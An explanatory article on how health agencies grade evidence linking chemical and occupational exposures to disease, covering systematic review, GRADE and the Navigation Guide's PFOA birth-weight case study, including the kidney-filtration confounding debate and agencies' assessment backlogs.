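# Evidence grading for environmental and occupational health hazards

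## Why environmental health needed its own way of grading evidence

Evidence grading for environmental and occupational health is a set of procedures for deciding how far to trust research linking an exposure, such as a solvent, a dust or a pesticide, to a disease. Health agencies use these procedures when they have to declare whether an exposure can cause harm. Most of the methods come from clinical medicine, where researchers developed them from the early 1990s onward to compare treatments. Since about 2011, several groups, including teams at the US National Toxicology Program, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the University of California, San Francisco, have been adapting them to substances that are not treatments.

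Medicine's procedures needed adapting because they rely on randomized controlled trials, which environmental researchers cannot run. In a trial of a pill, researchers randomly choose half of a group of volunteers to receive it, give the other half a dummy pill, and later compare their health. Random assignment spreads smoking, income, age and everything else about evenly across the two halves, so a clear difference between them probably comes from the pill. No ethics committee would allow the same trial with a suspected poison.

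Drugs and industrial chemicals also differ in whether testing comes before exposure. Woodruff and Sutton (2010), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, contrasted a drug, which goes through laboratory, animal and human experiments before it reaches the market, with an industrial chemical, which people typically encounter before any regulator has examined it. Morgan, Thayer and colleagues (2016), in *GRADE*, give an estimate of 85,000 chemicals in commerce, and nobody has tested the vast majority of them for toxicity.

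That leaves assessors with three kinds of evidence, called evidence streams. Human evidence comes almost entirely from observational studies, in which researchers record who was exposed to the substance in daily life or at work and who later fell ill. The usual problem is confounding, where a third factor is associated with the exposure and also affects the disease. If painters smoke more than office clerks, researchers comparing the two groups' lungs may attribute damage from smoking to paint.

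Animal evidence comes mostly from experiments on rats and mice. Researchers can assign the animals to groups at random and control the dose, which deals with most confounding, but the results apply directly only to rodents, often at doses far higher than people encounter. Mechanistic evidence comes from cells, molecules and physiology, and bears on how a substance could cause harm. By the time Morgan and colleagues wrote, the National Toxicology Program's Tox21 project had run about 10,000 chemicals through some 75 tests on cells and biochemical reactions. A reaction in one of these tests doesn't by itself show that a chemical makes people ill.

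An assessor has to weigh all of this together, but *The Navigation Guide Systematic Review Methodology* (Woodruff and Sutton, 2014) found no agreed method in clinical medicine for doing so. *A review of methods used for hazard identification and risk assessment* (Chartres, Bero and Norris, 2019) describes further complications. Disease may appear long after exposure. Many exposures are mixtures, which makes it hard to isolate the harmful ingredient. Researchers also measure harm in many different ways. For triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient, reviewers counted more than 100 outcome measures in the studies of non-human mammals alone.

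### Hazard, risk and the four steps

In this field, a hazard is the capacity of an agent to cause harm under some circumstances, and risk is the probability and size of that harm at a given exposure. Household bleach is hazardous because it can burn skin and eyes. The risk is close to zero while the bottle stays capped on a high shelf, but considerable once a toddler can reach it. Locking the cupboard lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

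Assessors keep the two apart by working in steps. The EPA follows four that the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set out in 1983. The World Health Organization's *Framework for the use of systematic review in chemical risk assessment* (2021) illustrates them with farm workers exposed to the insecticide chlorpyrifos. In hazard identification, assessors determine whether chlorpyrifos causes peripheral neuropathy, a form of nerve damage, in humans. In dose-response assessment, they estimate how much the relative risk of neuropathy rises with each extra 10 micrograms a day. In exposure assessment, they establish how much of the insecticide gets into farm workers' bodies. In risk characterization, they combine these results to estimate how many cases the insecticide is causing now. Risk managers decide separately whether to issue protective gear.

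Evidence grading is used mainly in hazard identification, the step that establishes whether an exposure can cause harm. Even a firm conclusion that it can does not show how many people will fall ill, so it is a mistake to read the cancer groups of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), a WHO body that classifies hazards, as a ranking of danger.

### Narrative reviews and their faults

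*The Navigation Guide*, a news article (Barrett 2014), quotes Bruce Lanphear, a health scientist at Simon Fraser University: "There's a boatload of new evidence coming out every month." For decades the standard way to cope was to ask one or more specialists to read the literature on a chemical and write up their conclusions, in what methodologists call a narrative review. The quality of such a review depends on the specialists, and readers usually cannot check how they chose their studies or why they trusted some and discounted others.

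Medicine also relied on such reviews until researchers checked them against the trials. In 1992 Elliott Antman and colleagues compared expert advice on treating heart attacks with the pooled results of randomized trials. According to Woodruff and Sutton, some experts had left out treatments that worked, while others recommended treatments that were useless or even dangerous.

The case against narrative reviews is weaker in environmental health, or at least different. Woodruff and Sutton checked 14 reviews of PFOA, a persistent chemical that makes products repel oil and water, for the features of a good systematic review. Thirteen had a stated question, nine had a summary table of findings, and three had criteria for including studies. Two gave even limited information about the search, and one assessed the quality of individual studies. None combined the human and animal evidence into an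 overall rating.

None of this proves the reviewers wrong. One group flatly called PFOA a known developmental toxicant, and a systematic review by the San Francisco team later supported that conclusion. But nobody could trace how the earlier group had reached it. Woodruff and Sutton also did the scoring themselves, using a list of criteria that their own method fully met.

Being able to trace how an agency reached its conclusion matters most when agencies disagree, as national and international bodies have over the weedkiller glyphosate and the plastics chemical bisphenol A. Chartres and colleagues think weak review methods may be part of the reason. If neither agency documents its judgments, an outsider cannot tell whether they used different studies or interpreted the same ones differently.

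### Systematic review and PECO

A systematic review follows a published protocol to find, appraise and combine all studies on one question. WHO traces the method to meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of several studies into one estimate. By the 1990s it had become clear that pooling could make a biased set of studies look more reliable than it was. Studies with unremarkable results might never have been published, the published studies might have been flawed, and reviewers might have chosen the ones they liked. The protocol guards against this last problem by committing reviewers in advance to where they will search, which studies they will include and how they will judge them.

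The protocol starts from a question in a fixed form. Clinical reviewers use PICO (population, intervention, comparator and outcome), and environmental reviewers replace the intervention with an exposure to get PECO. In the chlorpyrifos example, the population would be farm workers, the exposure chlorpyrifos, the comparator workers with little or no contact with it, and the outcome peripheral neuropathy. Reviewers first have to break some exposures into components. Morgan and colleagues cite a review of wind farms in which the reviewers defined the exposure as the turbines' physical emissions (noise, infrasound, shadow flicker and electromagnetic radiation) and compared it with no such emissions.

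A systematic review takes time, money and people, including information specialists and statisticians as well as toxicologists. WHO accepts that agencies will sometimes skip steps, but asks them not to call the result a systematic review if they have dropped the protocol, the comprehensive search or the appraisal of individual studies.

Few agencies had got that far by 2017, when Chartres and colleagues searched the websites of 19 national and international organizations that assess environmental hazards and wrote to officials for whatever they could not find. Five organizations dropped out, three of them because they relied on other bodies' hazard findings. Of the remaining 14, five said they used systematic reviews. Only one, the Office of Health Assessment and Translation (OHAT) in the US National Toxicology Program, met all 11 items on a standard quality checklist for such reviews. Ten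 of the 14 assessed the quality of individual studies, but only three used explicit criteria that others could apply.

OHAT met all 18 criteria that applied to it, and IARC met 12 of 18. The EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which assessed the toxicity of chemicals, met 7 of 20. The EPA office that evaluates chemicals in commerce under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) met 3 of 22, and Australia's pesticide regulator met none.

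Those numbers measure documentation more than practice. Chartres and colleagues scored what organizations had written about their methods and did not check it against finished assessments. The Australian regulator got its zero because it had published nothing on the subject. Organizations that accepted the offer to correct their entries also tended to score higher. Only one person extracted the data, and the numbers are from 2017. The EPA has since rewritten its methods for both IRIS and TSCA.

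### GRADE

After finding and describing the studies, reviewers still have to judge how sure to be of the result. Much of the field has turned to GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) for this, a system that a working group of mostly clinical researchers has been developing since 2000. Cochrane, the international network that reviews medical treatments, and WHO both use it.

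Reviewers using GRADE rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low. OHAT calls this "confidence", and the San Francisco team calls it "quality". *Systematic Review and Evidence Integration for Literature-Based Environmental Health Science Assessments* (Rooney, Boyles and colleagues, 2014) defines the highest and lowest OHAT ratings. High confidence means that the link found in the studies very probably reflects the true effect, and that further research is very unlikely to change the reviewers' confidence in it. Very low confidence means that the true effect probably differs from that link, and that further research is very likely to change the reviewers' confidence.

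In standard GRADE a body of randomized trials starts at high and a body of observational studies at low, which puts nearly all human evidence on pollutants near the bottom before anyone has read it. The groups adapting the system have moved that starting point in different ways. From wherever they start, reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons and raise it for three. Suppose they want to know whether a paint solvent damages the hearing of painters:

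| Factor | Effect on rating | What it might look like for the solvent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Researchers relied on deaf painters' memories of what they breathed 20 years ago |
| Inconsistency | Down | Some studies show severe hearing loss, others none, and nobody can explain the gap |
| Indirectness | Down | The studies are of rats, or of a related solvent |
| Imprecision | Down | There were so few painters that the results fit both no effect and a serious one |
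| Publication bias | Down | Researchers who found no hearing loss probably never published |
| Large effect | Up | Painters lose their hearing at many times the rate of similar workers |
| Dose-response | Up | The more solvent painters breathe, the worse they hear |
| Confounding that works against the finding | Up | Painters had quieter workplaces than the comparison group and still heard worse |

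Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design or conduct has pushed its result away from the truth, and it takes up more of reviewers' time than any other factor in the table. Applying any of these factors takes judgment, and Morgan and colleagues do not claim that GRADE removes the need for it. Two careful people can disagree about how much inconsistency is too much. GRADE requires users to write down each reason for changing a rating so that others can dispute it.

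Clinical evidence grading is a poor match for environmental health because, as Barrett notes, clinical reviewers mainly ask whether something heals, while environmental reviewers mainly ask whether it harms and have few or no trials but much more toxicology. GRADE has no explicit place for mechanistic evidence, but Morgan and colleagues suggest using it to inform judgments of indirectness. In the wind farm review, for example, direct evidence on shadow flicker from turbines was of low quality, but the reviewers could infer from other research that flicker might set off seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

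Uptake of formal evidence grading has been patchy, even among systematic reviewers. *Systems for rating bodies of evidence used in systematic reviews* surveyed 177 systematic reviews on air pollution and reproductive or children's health. Only 18 formally rated the body of evidence, and they used nine different approaches.

### A short chronology

IARC was early to adopt written criteria for judging cancer evidence and, according to WHO, has published them since 1971. It issued a Preamble to its monographs in 1991 and revised it in 2006 and 2019.

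The attempt to adapt medicine's methods began later, in 2009, when Woodruff, Sutton and other scientists and clinicians started work on the Navigation Guide, a version of GRADE for environmental exposures. They published the method in 2011 and its first full test, on PFOA and fetal growth, in 2014. The National Toxicology Program set up OHAT in 2011. Birnbaum, Thayer and colleagues announced its draft method in 2013 in *Implementing Systematic Review at the National Toxicology Program*, and Rooney and colleagues published the developed version in 2014. OHAT issued a handbook in 2015 and updated it in 2019.

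Outside pressure led the EPA to change how it assessed evidence. In 2011 Congress directed it to follow the National Research Council's recommendations in the IRIS program. In 2014 a Council committee judged that the program's "weight of evidence" process had little scientific use. The Lautenberg Act of 2016, which overhauled TSCA, also brought systematic review into the EPA's evaluations of chemicals in commerce.

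The GRADE Working Group formed a project group for environmental and occupational health in 2014. In 2024, Julian Higgins and colleagues published ROBINS-E, a tool for judging the risk of bias in observational studies of exposures. *GRADE guidance 40* (Senerth, Whaley and colleagues, 2025) explains how decision-makers in the field should move from evidence ratings to decisions.

### The chain of steps

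The groups disagree on a good many details, but reviewers in all of them go through something close to the sequence that Rooney and colleagues laid out for OHAT:

1. They state the question in PECO form and write the protocol. If they have to change it midway, they record what they changed, when and why.
2. They search several databases and screen what comes back, first by title and abstract and then by full text.
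3. They copy the relevant data from each study into a common form.
4. They judge the risk of bias in each study, human or animal, using criteria that suit its design.
5. They rate the certainty of the human and the animal evidence separately for each outcome, moving down or up from a starting level.
6. They translate those ratings into levels of evidence for a health effect.
7. They combine the streams, mechanistic evidence included, and name the hazard in one of a few fixed phrases. The Navigation Guide has five, from "known to be toxic" to "probably not toxic".

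## The Navigation Guide, from question to conclusion

The Navigation Guide has four steps, in which reviewers specify a question, select the evidence, rate its quality and strength, and grade a recommendation for protecting public health. Its developers first tried the method in three papers on whether exposure to PFOA before birth reduces fetal growth. Johnson, Sutton and colleagues (2014) reviewed the human studies in *Systematic Review of Human Evidence for PFOA Effects on Fetal Growth*. Koustas, Lam and colleagues (2014) reviewed the animal studies in *Systematic Review of Nonhuman Evidence for PFOA Effects on Fetal Growth*. Lam, Koustas and colleagues (2014) combined the human and animal evidence in *Integration of Animal and Human Evidence for PFOA Effects on Fetal Growth*.

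PFOA was a suitable chemical for a trial run of the Navigation Guide. Manufacturers had used it for more than 50 years, over 95% of Americans had it in their blood, and the body takes roughly three and a half years to eliminate half of it. Researchers had studied it in both people and animals, and earlier reviewers had disagreed about what the studies meant.

The team lacked the resources for the fourth step, so the case study ends with a conclusion about toxicity and makes no recommendation. In a full review, reviewers would also consider how widespread exposure is, what could replace the chemical and what people value. A chemical "known to be toxic" might then get only a discretionary recommendation, while a "possibly toxic" one might get a strong recommendation.

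### The question and the search

The population in the PECO question was humans before or during pregnancy or in early development. The exposure was PFOA or its salts, and the outcomes were birth weight, length and other measures of size. The comparator was people with lower exposure, since a group with no PFOA would be very hard to find. The team wrote a parallel question for animals, where experimenters can keep an unexposed control group.

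In spring 2012 the reviewers searched PubMed, Embase, Web of Science and several smaller databases, with no limit on language or date, and found 3,023 records on humans. Two people screened them independently, spending about 12 seconds on each abstract, and a third checked a 5% sample. Seventeen articles remained after screening, and the reviewers found one more in those articles' reference lists. The 18 studies contained 19 data sets from nine countries, with 17 to 11,737 participants each.

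The systematic search for animal studies produced 2,049 records, and 21 studies met the inclusion criteria. That was nearly twice as many as Koustas and colleagues had found with an unsystematic search when the project began.

The published articles often lacked data that the reviewers needed. Johnson and colleagues sent 13 requests to researchers who had conducted human studies and got six answers, three with the missing statistics and three with raw data. All 21 animal papers had gaps, and the original researchers supplied more data for 18 of them.

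### Risk of bias

Two reviewers rated the risk of bias in each human data set on eight points: recruitment, blinding, exposure measurement, confounding, missing data, selective reporting, financial conflicts of interest, and any other apparent problems. They rated the risk on each point as low, probably low, probably high or high. If they still disagreed after two colleagues had joined the discussion, they took the less favorable rating.

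They concluded that the risk of bias was generally low. The commonest problems were confounding, exposure measurement and conflict of interest.

The rule on confounding was lenient, though. Johnson and colleagues rated a study "low risk" if it had adjusted for the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. They did not require adjustment for smoking or the mother's weight, although several of the studies had adjusted for them. They also did not require adjustment for the mother's kidney function, and this omission became the main objection to the result.

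### Pooling the human studies

Johnson and colleagues could pool nine of the 18 studies, covering 4,149 births. These nine gave the change in birth weight for each extra nanogram of PFOA per milliliter of maternal or umbilical cord blood, or came with data from which the reviewers could calculate it. For each extra 1 ng/mL, babies weighed 18.9 g less on average, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of 7.9 to 29.8 g less.

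The reviewers used a US survey from 2003–2004 to show what this could mean for a population. Pregnant women at the 95th percentile had 3.0 ng/mL more PFOA in their blood than women at the median, which corresponds to a 56.7 g difference in birth weight. If the average American baby gained that much, the share weighing under 2,500 g, the usual cut-off for low birth weight, would fall from 8.6% to 7.6%, or by about 40,000 babies a year. The reviewers point out that the gain would be uneven, because women who already have little PFOA in their blood may not benefit.

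They then tested how far the estimate depended on particular choices:

| Analysis | Reduction in birth weight per 1 ng/mL (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Nine studies, as published or recalculated | 18.9 g (7.9 to 29.8) |
| Without a German study of 33 births that adjusted for nothing | 17.4 g (8.0 to 26.8) |
| Without a Danish study with a financial conflict of interest | 22.7 g (8.4 to 36.9) |
| With a study of births in the Ohio Valley added | 15.4 g (4.3 to 26.5) |
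| Using figures unadjusted for any confounder | 30.9 g (12.5 to 49.3) |

The association holds after every change. But adjusting for known confounders cut it by more than a third, from 30.9 g to 18.9 g, and a skeptic could reasonably expect better adjustment to cut it further. The adjusted results also agreed with one another better than the unadjusted ones did, with the share of variation between studies that chance could not explain falling from 66% to 38%. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that the adjusted figure was closer to the truth.

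The Ohio Valley study matters more than its one row suggests, because if PFOA holds back fetal growth, the effect should be easier to detect where exposure is high. People in parts of Ohio and West Virginia had been drinking water contaminated with PFOA, and researchers put the median level in pregnant women there at roughly 7 to 18 ng/mL, compared with 1 to 5 in the pooled studies. Yet Savitz and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship of Perfluorooctanoic Acid Exposure to Pregnancy Outcome Based on Birth Records*, found birth weight largely unrelated to estimated PFOA. Because they had modeled the women's exposure instead of measuring it in blood, Johnson and colleagues rated the exposure data at "probably high" risk of bias and left the study out of the main estimate.

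### From quality to strength

The reviewers next rated the human evidence as a whole. The Guide starts human observational studies at "moderate", whereas GRADE starts them at "low". Woodruff and Sutton list this among the Guide's main departures from clinical practice. The reviewers considered the five reasons for lowering the rating and the three for raising it, and left it at "moderate". They judged the studies consistent enough, and the confidence interval narrow enough, not to lower it. Several studies showed birth weight falling steadily as PFOA rose, but not convincingly enough to raise it. GRADE's usual test for a large effect, a doubling of risk, didn't suit an outcome measured in grams, and the reviewers didn't think the effect was large.

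In clinical medicine the rating would end there. The Guide adds a second one, for strength, which sets out what reviewers may conclude from studies of that quality. To choose it they consider the quality rating, the direction of the effect, the chance that a new study would change the conclusion, and any other notable feature of the data. There are four labels, adapted mostly from IARC's cancer classifications. For human evidence they mean roughly this:

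| Label | When reviewers use it |
|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence of toxicity | Studies link the exposure to harm, reviewers can rule out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence", and future studies probably won't change the conclusion much |
| Limited evidence of toxicity | Studies link the exposure to harm, but reviewers cannot rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence, and new results could overturn the conclusion |
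| Inadequate evidence of toxicity | The studies are too few, small, poor or inconsistent to judge |
| Evidence of lack of toxicity | More than one good study, across the full range of exposures people encounter, finds no link, and reviewers can rule out chance, bias and confounding |

Johnson and colleagues rated the evidence "sufficient". To judge whether a new study could change that conclusion, they calculated what a hypothetical study, as precise as the best one in the pool, would have to find. It would have to show birth weight rising by 18 g per ng/mL for the pooled confidence interval to reach zero, and by 225 g per ng/mL for the pooled estimate to change sign. They thought either result unlikely.

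This is a good test of whether one new study could outweigh the existing nine. It doesn't help if all nine share a flaw, because a tenth with the same flaw would give similar results. The reviewers also acknowledge as a limitation that they devised the test during the review and had not included it in the protocol.

### The animal evidence

The Guide initially rates evidence from animal experiments as "high" quality because researchers control the dose and the animals differ little from one another. Of the 21 studies, 15 used mice or rats and six used chickens, zebrafish, salmon or fruit flies.

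Koustas and colleagues pooled eight data sets, all from studies that gave pregnant mice PFOA by stomach tube and weighed their pups at or soon after birth. They left out rats partly because female rats clear PFOA within hours, while female mice take about 17 days. They also left out doses of 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day and above, since high doses can kill part of a litter. For each extra milligram per kilogram a day, pups weighed 0.023 g less (95% CI 0.016 to 0.029). Pups in the control groups averaged 1.57 g, so the loss was about 1.5%. The eight data sets differed no more than chance would explain. Results from the other mammal studies were less consistent, with low doses generally linked to slightly heavier offspring and high doses to lighter ones.

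The reviewers lowered the mammal evidence to "moderate" because most researchers had not reported concealing which animals would get which dose, or weighing the pups without knowing the dose. They downgraded the studies of birds, fish and flies to "low", partly because an embryo in an egg injected with PFOA is a doubtful model for a human fetus, and set those studies aside. They rated the strength of the mammal evidence "sufficient", a rating that a single appropriate study in a single species can meet under the Guide's definition for animals.

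Lam and colleagues tried to convert the mouse doses, which were given by stomach tube, into equivalent human blood levels, but had too little data. The mouse studies are therefore evidence that PFOA can reduce fetal growth, but they cannot confirm the figure of 18.9 g.

### The combined label

The last operation is a lookup. Reviewers take the strength labels for the human and animal evidence and read off the conclusion:

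| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any rating | Known to be toxic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Probably toxic |
| Limited | Limited, inadequate or lack of toxicity | Possibly toxic |

The other two conclusions are "not classifiable" and "probably not toxic". Lam and colleagues rated both streams of evidence "sufficient", so they concluded that PFOA is "known to be toxic" to human reproduction and development.

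The animal rating did not affect this result, because under the Guide's rules "sufficient" human evidence determines the label on its own. If the reviewers had rated the human evidence "limited", the animal evidence would have counted, and PFOA would have been labeled "probably toxic".

Some of the reviewers thought "probably toxic" was the better description anyway. All of them accepted the definitions but interpreted the words "known" and "probably" differently. They resolved this by going back to the definitions, and everyone agreed to the statement. Lam and colleagues concluded that the Guide needed more objective criteria for its labels. They also noted that the public consistently misreads phrases such as "very unlikely" in climate reports, and that nobody had tested how decision-makers would understand the Guide's terms.

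### Kidney filtration

Whether PFOA is "known" or "probably" toxic depends on whether reviewers can rule out confounding in the human studies, and kidney function gives them a reason to doubt that they can. During the first half of pregnancy, a woman's kidneys increase the rate at which they filter blood by about 50%. Women whose filtration rises less tend to have smaller babies. Because the kidneys also remove PFOA, these women keep more of it in their blood. Studies would then link higher PFOA levels to smaller babies even if PFOA had no effect on the fetus.

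Lam and colleagues answered that this argument cannot apply to the animal experiments, where researchers set the dose. They had also searched for studies of kidney filtration and birth weight and found too little evidence that the two are connected. They accepted that they could not disprove the idea, but saw no reason to lower the rating.

The first answer is a good argument that PFOA can harm a fetus, but an awkward defense of the "sufficient" rating for human evidence, because the Guide rates each stream of evidence separately and combines them only at the end. Lam and colleagues cited the strength of the animal data as a reason not to downgrade the human evidence, so the animal data influenced the human rating before the combining step.

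The second answer soon went out of date. *Maternal Glomerular Filtration Rate in Pregnancy and Fetal Size* (Morken, Travlos and colleagues, 2014) found that, among 953 women, those with higher filtration rates had heavier babies. The study appeared too late for the Guide's review.

Verner, Loccisano and colleagues (2015), in *Associations of Perfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) with Lower Birth Weight*, used those data and two smaller studies to estimate how much of the association filtration could produce. They ran 250,000 simulations of how PFOA moves through a pregnant woman's body, varying body weight, kidney filtration, the starting level of PFOA and other factors. Simulated birth weight depended only on filtration and chance, yet each extra 1 ng/mL of PFOA in cord blood was associated with a birth weight 7.1 g lower. Their pooled estimate from real studies was 14.7 g lower, so filtration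 could account for about half of the association.

That share is uncertain. When Verner and colleagues halved or doubled two of their assumptions together, the simulated figure ranged from 2.4 g, a sixth of the real association, to 23.3 g, more than the whole association. They did not think their results contradicted the Guide's conclusion, because part of the association remained under their main assumptions. Similarly, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) panel accepted in *Risk to human health related to the presence of perfluorooctane sulfonic acid* (2018) that PFOA is associated with lower birth weight, and noted that filtration might explain around half of the link.

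In the simulation, the false association appeared only after the third month of pregnancy, so studies that drew blood earlier should be almost free of it. EFSA's next opinion, *Risk to human health related to the presence of perfluoroalkyl substances* (2020), describes a meta-analysis that Kyle Steenland and colleagues published in 2018. Across 24 studies that measured PFOA in blood, birth weight fell by 11 g per ng/mL, and the association was weaker in studies that drew blood early. When Steenland and colleagues added the Ohio Valley women, whose exposure was estimated with models, the estimate shrank to 1.0 g and was no longer statistically significant. Adding Ohio Valley data to the Guide's own analysis in 2014 had reduced its estimate only from 18.9 g to 15.4 g.

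The Ohio Valley data are useful here because modelled exposure doesn't depend on how fast a woman's kidneys work, but errors in the modelling could hide a real effect. Steenland (2020), in *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health*, concluded that the reductions in birth weight may be due to confounding or to reverse causality, in which something about carrying a small baby raises the mother's PFOA.

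Other results point the other way. *Maternal serum levels of perfluoroalkyl substances in early pregnancy*, a Swedish study that drew blood at a median of 10 weeks, reported generally larger effects of PFOA on birth weight than earlier studies with similar timing. *Birth weight in relation to maternal and neonatal biomarker concentration* (2025) pooled 53 studies of PFOS, a closely related chemical that poses the same problem. Birth weight fell by 30.3 g for each increase of about 2.7-fold in PFOS (one natural-log unit), and still by 23.6 g in the studies with early samples. EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Assessment for Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* (2025) also includes birth weight among the effects used to work out a reference dose, the daily intake the agency considers unlikely to cause harm over a lifetime.

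Studies that count low-weight babies, instead of averaging birth weights, have found less of an effect. *The relationship between maternal perfluoroalkylated substances exposure and low birth weight* (Cao, Qu and colleagues, 2021) pooled six studies and found no significant link between PFOA and low birth weight. This is compatible with a small drop in average weight, because a shift of a few grams moves few babies below the 2,500 g threshold. Johnson and colleagues had a similar reason for preferring average weight, which uses more of the information in each study.

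The evidence that PFOA can reduce fetal growth has held up better than the claim that reviewers can rule out confounding in the human studies. Anyone who now doubts that claim should rate the human evidence "limited" under the Guide's definitions. The mouse evidence would still be "sufficient", so PFOA would be classified as "probably toxic", the label some of the 2014 reviewers wanted.

### Later cases and other reviews

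The San Francisco team and its collaborators went on to review other exposures. They rated the human evidence that flame retardants called PBDEs lower children's IQ as "sufficient", and a committee of the US National Academies relied on that review in 2017. They rated the evidence on air pollution and autism "limited" and the evidence on formaldehyde and asthma "sufficient".

WHO and the International Labour Organization (ILO) have used the method to help estimate how much disease work causes. PRHE's *Navigation Guide*, a web page from the San Francisco program that developed the method, reports that people who work more than 55 hours a week have a significantly higher risk of heart disease and stroke. IARC had already classified welding fumes as a cause of lung cancer, so for that hazard the reviewers collected the figures needed to estimate deaths. WHO and ILO also needed to know how many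 workers are exposed to each hazard. Studies that measure only exposure have no health outcome to rate, so the reviewers developed a separate way to judge their quality.

The C8 Science Panel, three scientists (including Steenland and Savitz) who assessed the health effects of PFOA, reached a different conclusion from the Guide's. In 2011 the panel judged that the chemical was probably not linked to low birth weight. Johnson and colleagues attributed the difference partly to timing, because three of the studies they pooled came out after the panel had reported. They had also asked researchers for unpublished figures, without which they could not have pooled several of the other studies. Newer studies and unpublished figures don't help with the problem of kidney filtration, which can distort new studies of blood levels as easily as old ones.

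## Finding and mapping the studies

Reviewers have to find the evidence on a chemical before they can rate it. The Navigation Guide's reviewers sorted through about 5,000 records to find 39 studies on PFOA and fetal growth. An agency responsible for thousands of chemicals has to repeat this work for each one, usually for many kinds of harm at once. This is one reason most chemicals have never had a full assessment.

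### Which studies count

The PECO question decides which records survive the sorting, and the hardest part of it to settle is often the comparator. In a drug trial the comparator is usually a placebo or a rival drug. With a pollutant as widespread as PFOA, reviewers have to decide which level of exposure to compare with which other level. Morgan, Whaley and colleagues, in *Identifying the PECO*, describe five ways to do this, depending on what reviewers already know. Their examples are about noise and hearing loss:

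| What reviewers know | What they compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing about the link | Each step up, across the whole range of exposure | Newborns' hearing for every extra 10 decibels during pregnancy |
| Not which levels to compare | The most and least exposed groups in the studies | The noisiest pregnancies against the quietest |
| One population's exposure | That population and another one | Commercial pilots against people in quiet occupations |
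| A level linked to harm | People above it and people below it | Industrial workers at 80 decibels or more against those below 80 |
| What a remedy could achieve | Exposure with the remedy and exposure now | Streets with a surface that cuts noise by 20 decibels against streets as they are |

The PFOA review shows how much the choice of comparator matters. Its comparator was people with lower exposure, so a study could qualify whatever its participants' blood levels. Nine studies, with typical levels of 1 to 5 ng/mL, produced the estimate that babies weigh 18.9 g less for each extra ng/mL. If a town with contaminated water asked whether women above 10 ng/mL have smaller babies than women below it, those nine studies would contribute little, because most of the women in them were below 10 ng/mL. With the same search and the same literature, the main evidence would then be the Ohio Valley study,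 which had median levels of roughly 7 to 18 ng/mL and found birth weight largely unrelated to PFOA.

Morgan and colleagues mention that a decision-maker might also ask how much PFOA causes a dangerous drop in birth weight. Reviewers would first have to decide how large a drop, in grams, counts as dangerous. Some reviews need no comparator. *Towards a framework for systematic reviews of the prevalence of exposure* describes WHO and ILO reviews that specify only a population and an exposure, because they ask how many workers face a hazard.

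Reviewers write the comparator into the protocol before they see any results, so that they can't try cut-offs of 5, 8 and 10 ng/mL and report whichever gives the most striking difference. The protocol also covers the search, the inclusion rules, how two screeners settle a disagreement, which data reviewers will extract and which analyses they will run. When reviewers can't choose a sensible cut-off until they have the studies, Morgan and colleagues let them take one from the data, for example by comparing the top and bottom quarters of exposure, as long as the protocol specifies the procedure. Inclusion rules of this kind concern a study's subject, whereas the EPA's TSCA office for a time used numerical quality scores to exclude studies.

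### The backlog

In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that more than 40,000 chemicals were active in American commerce. The 2016 overhaul of TSCA set deadlines for reviewing them, and the first set contained 10 chemicals, according to a later GAO report. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reported in 2026 that the EPA was under court order to finish ten final risk evaluations by December 31. At ten a year, evaluating 40,000 chemicals would take 4,000 years. The law has the EPA set priorities rather than evaluate them all, but at anything like this pace most of these chemicals will never get a full evaluation.

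The EPA also has to rule on each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell found that the agency completed 135 of these reviews in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before, and that the backlog grew by 19. The EPA must review each pesticide at least every 15 years. According to the National Law Review, 799 pesticide cases were due by the end of fiscal 2026, and the EPA had fallen behind on those too. IRIS, which used to produce many of the agency's toxicity assessments, has ended.

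A systematic review can take several years (Nykvist, Macura and colleagues, 2025, *Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening*). WHO describes two ways for agencies to save time. They can narrow the question, which keeps the review rigorous but may leave officials without the information they need. Or they can simplify the method, with a shorter search or a less thorough appraisal of each study, and accept a less accurate answer. To narrow its questions, an agency first has to know which topics have been studied.

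### Evidence maps

A systematic evidence map is a searchable inventory of what researchers have studied, with no conclusion about whether an exposure causes harm. Reviewers build one with a protocol, a PECO question and a comprehensive search, as they would for a systematic review, but they stop before combining the results.

The largest example in this field covers PFAS, the family of persistent fluorinated chemicals that includes PFOA. Shirke, Radke and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Evidence Map for the Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Universe*, started from an EPA list of 14,735 of them. After removing those that earlier EPA maps and assessments had covered, they ran a script that searched two databases, PubMed and Web of Science, for the names and synonyms of the remaining 14,229. It found nothing at all for 12,275. Information specialists corrected the searches for the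 other 1,954 by hand and carried 1,625 forward, leaving out anesthetics, among others. Then they narrowed down the records:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Database searches, without duplicates | 152,205 |
| After a keyword filter for human, animal and cell studies | 48,238 |
| After a machine-learning model and a filter on chemical names | 6,682 |
| Judged possibly relevant in a first screening | 3,012 |
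| With records from other sources and a second machine-learning pass | 5,136 |
| Kept for full-text reading | 1,323 |
| Met the PECO criteria | 391 |

The broad PECO criteria covered every health outcome in people of any age and in any mammal that had swallowed or inhaled a PFAS. The comparator rules were looser than most single-question reviews would allow. They allowed health surveillance of workers without a comparison group, and short poisoning tests on animals without a control group if the outcome was death, because all the animals had been alive at the start.

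Of the 391 studies, 347 were of animals and 44 of people. Reviewers then rated the risk of bias in all the human studies and in the 115 animal studies that lasted at least 21 days or looked at reproduction or development. They judged that 32 of the 44 human studies had little ability to detect an effect of any PFAS studied, mainly because participants' exposures differed too little. A finding of no effect in these studies is therefore weak evidence of safety.

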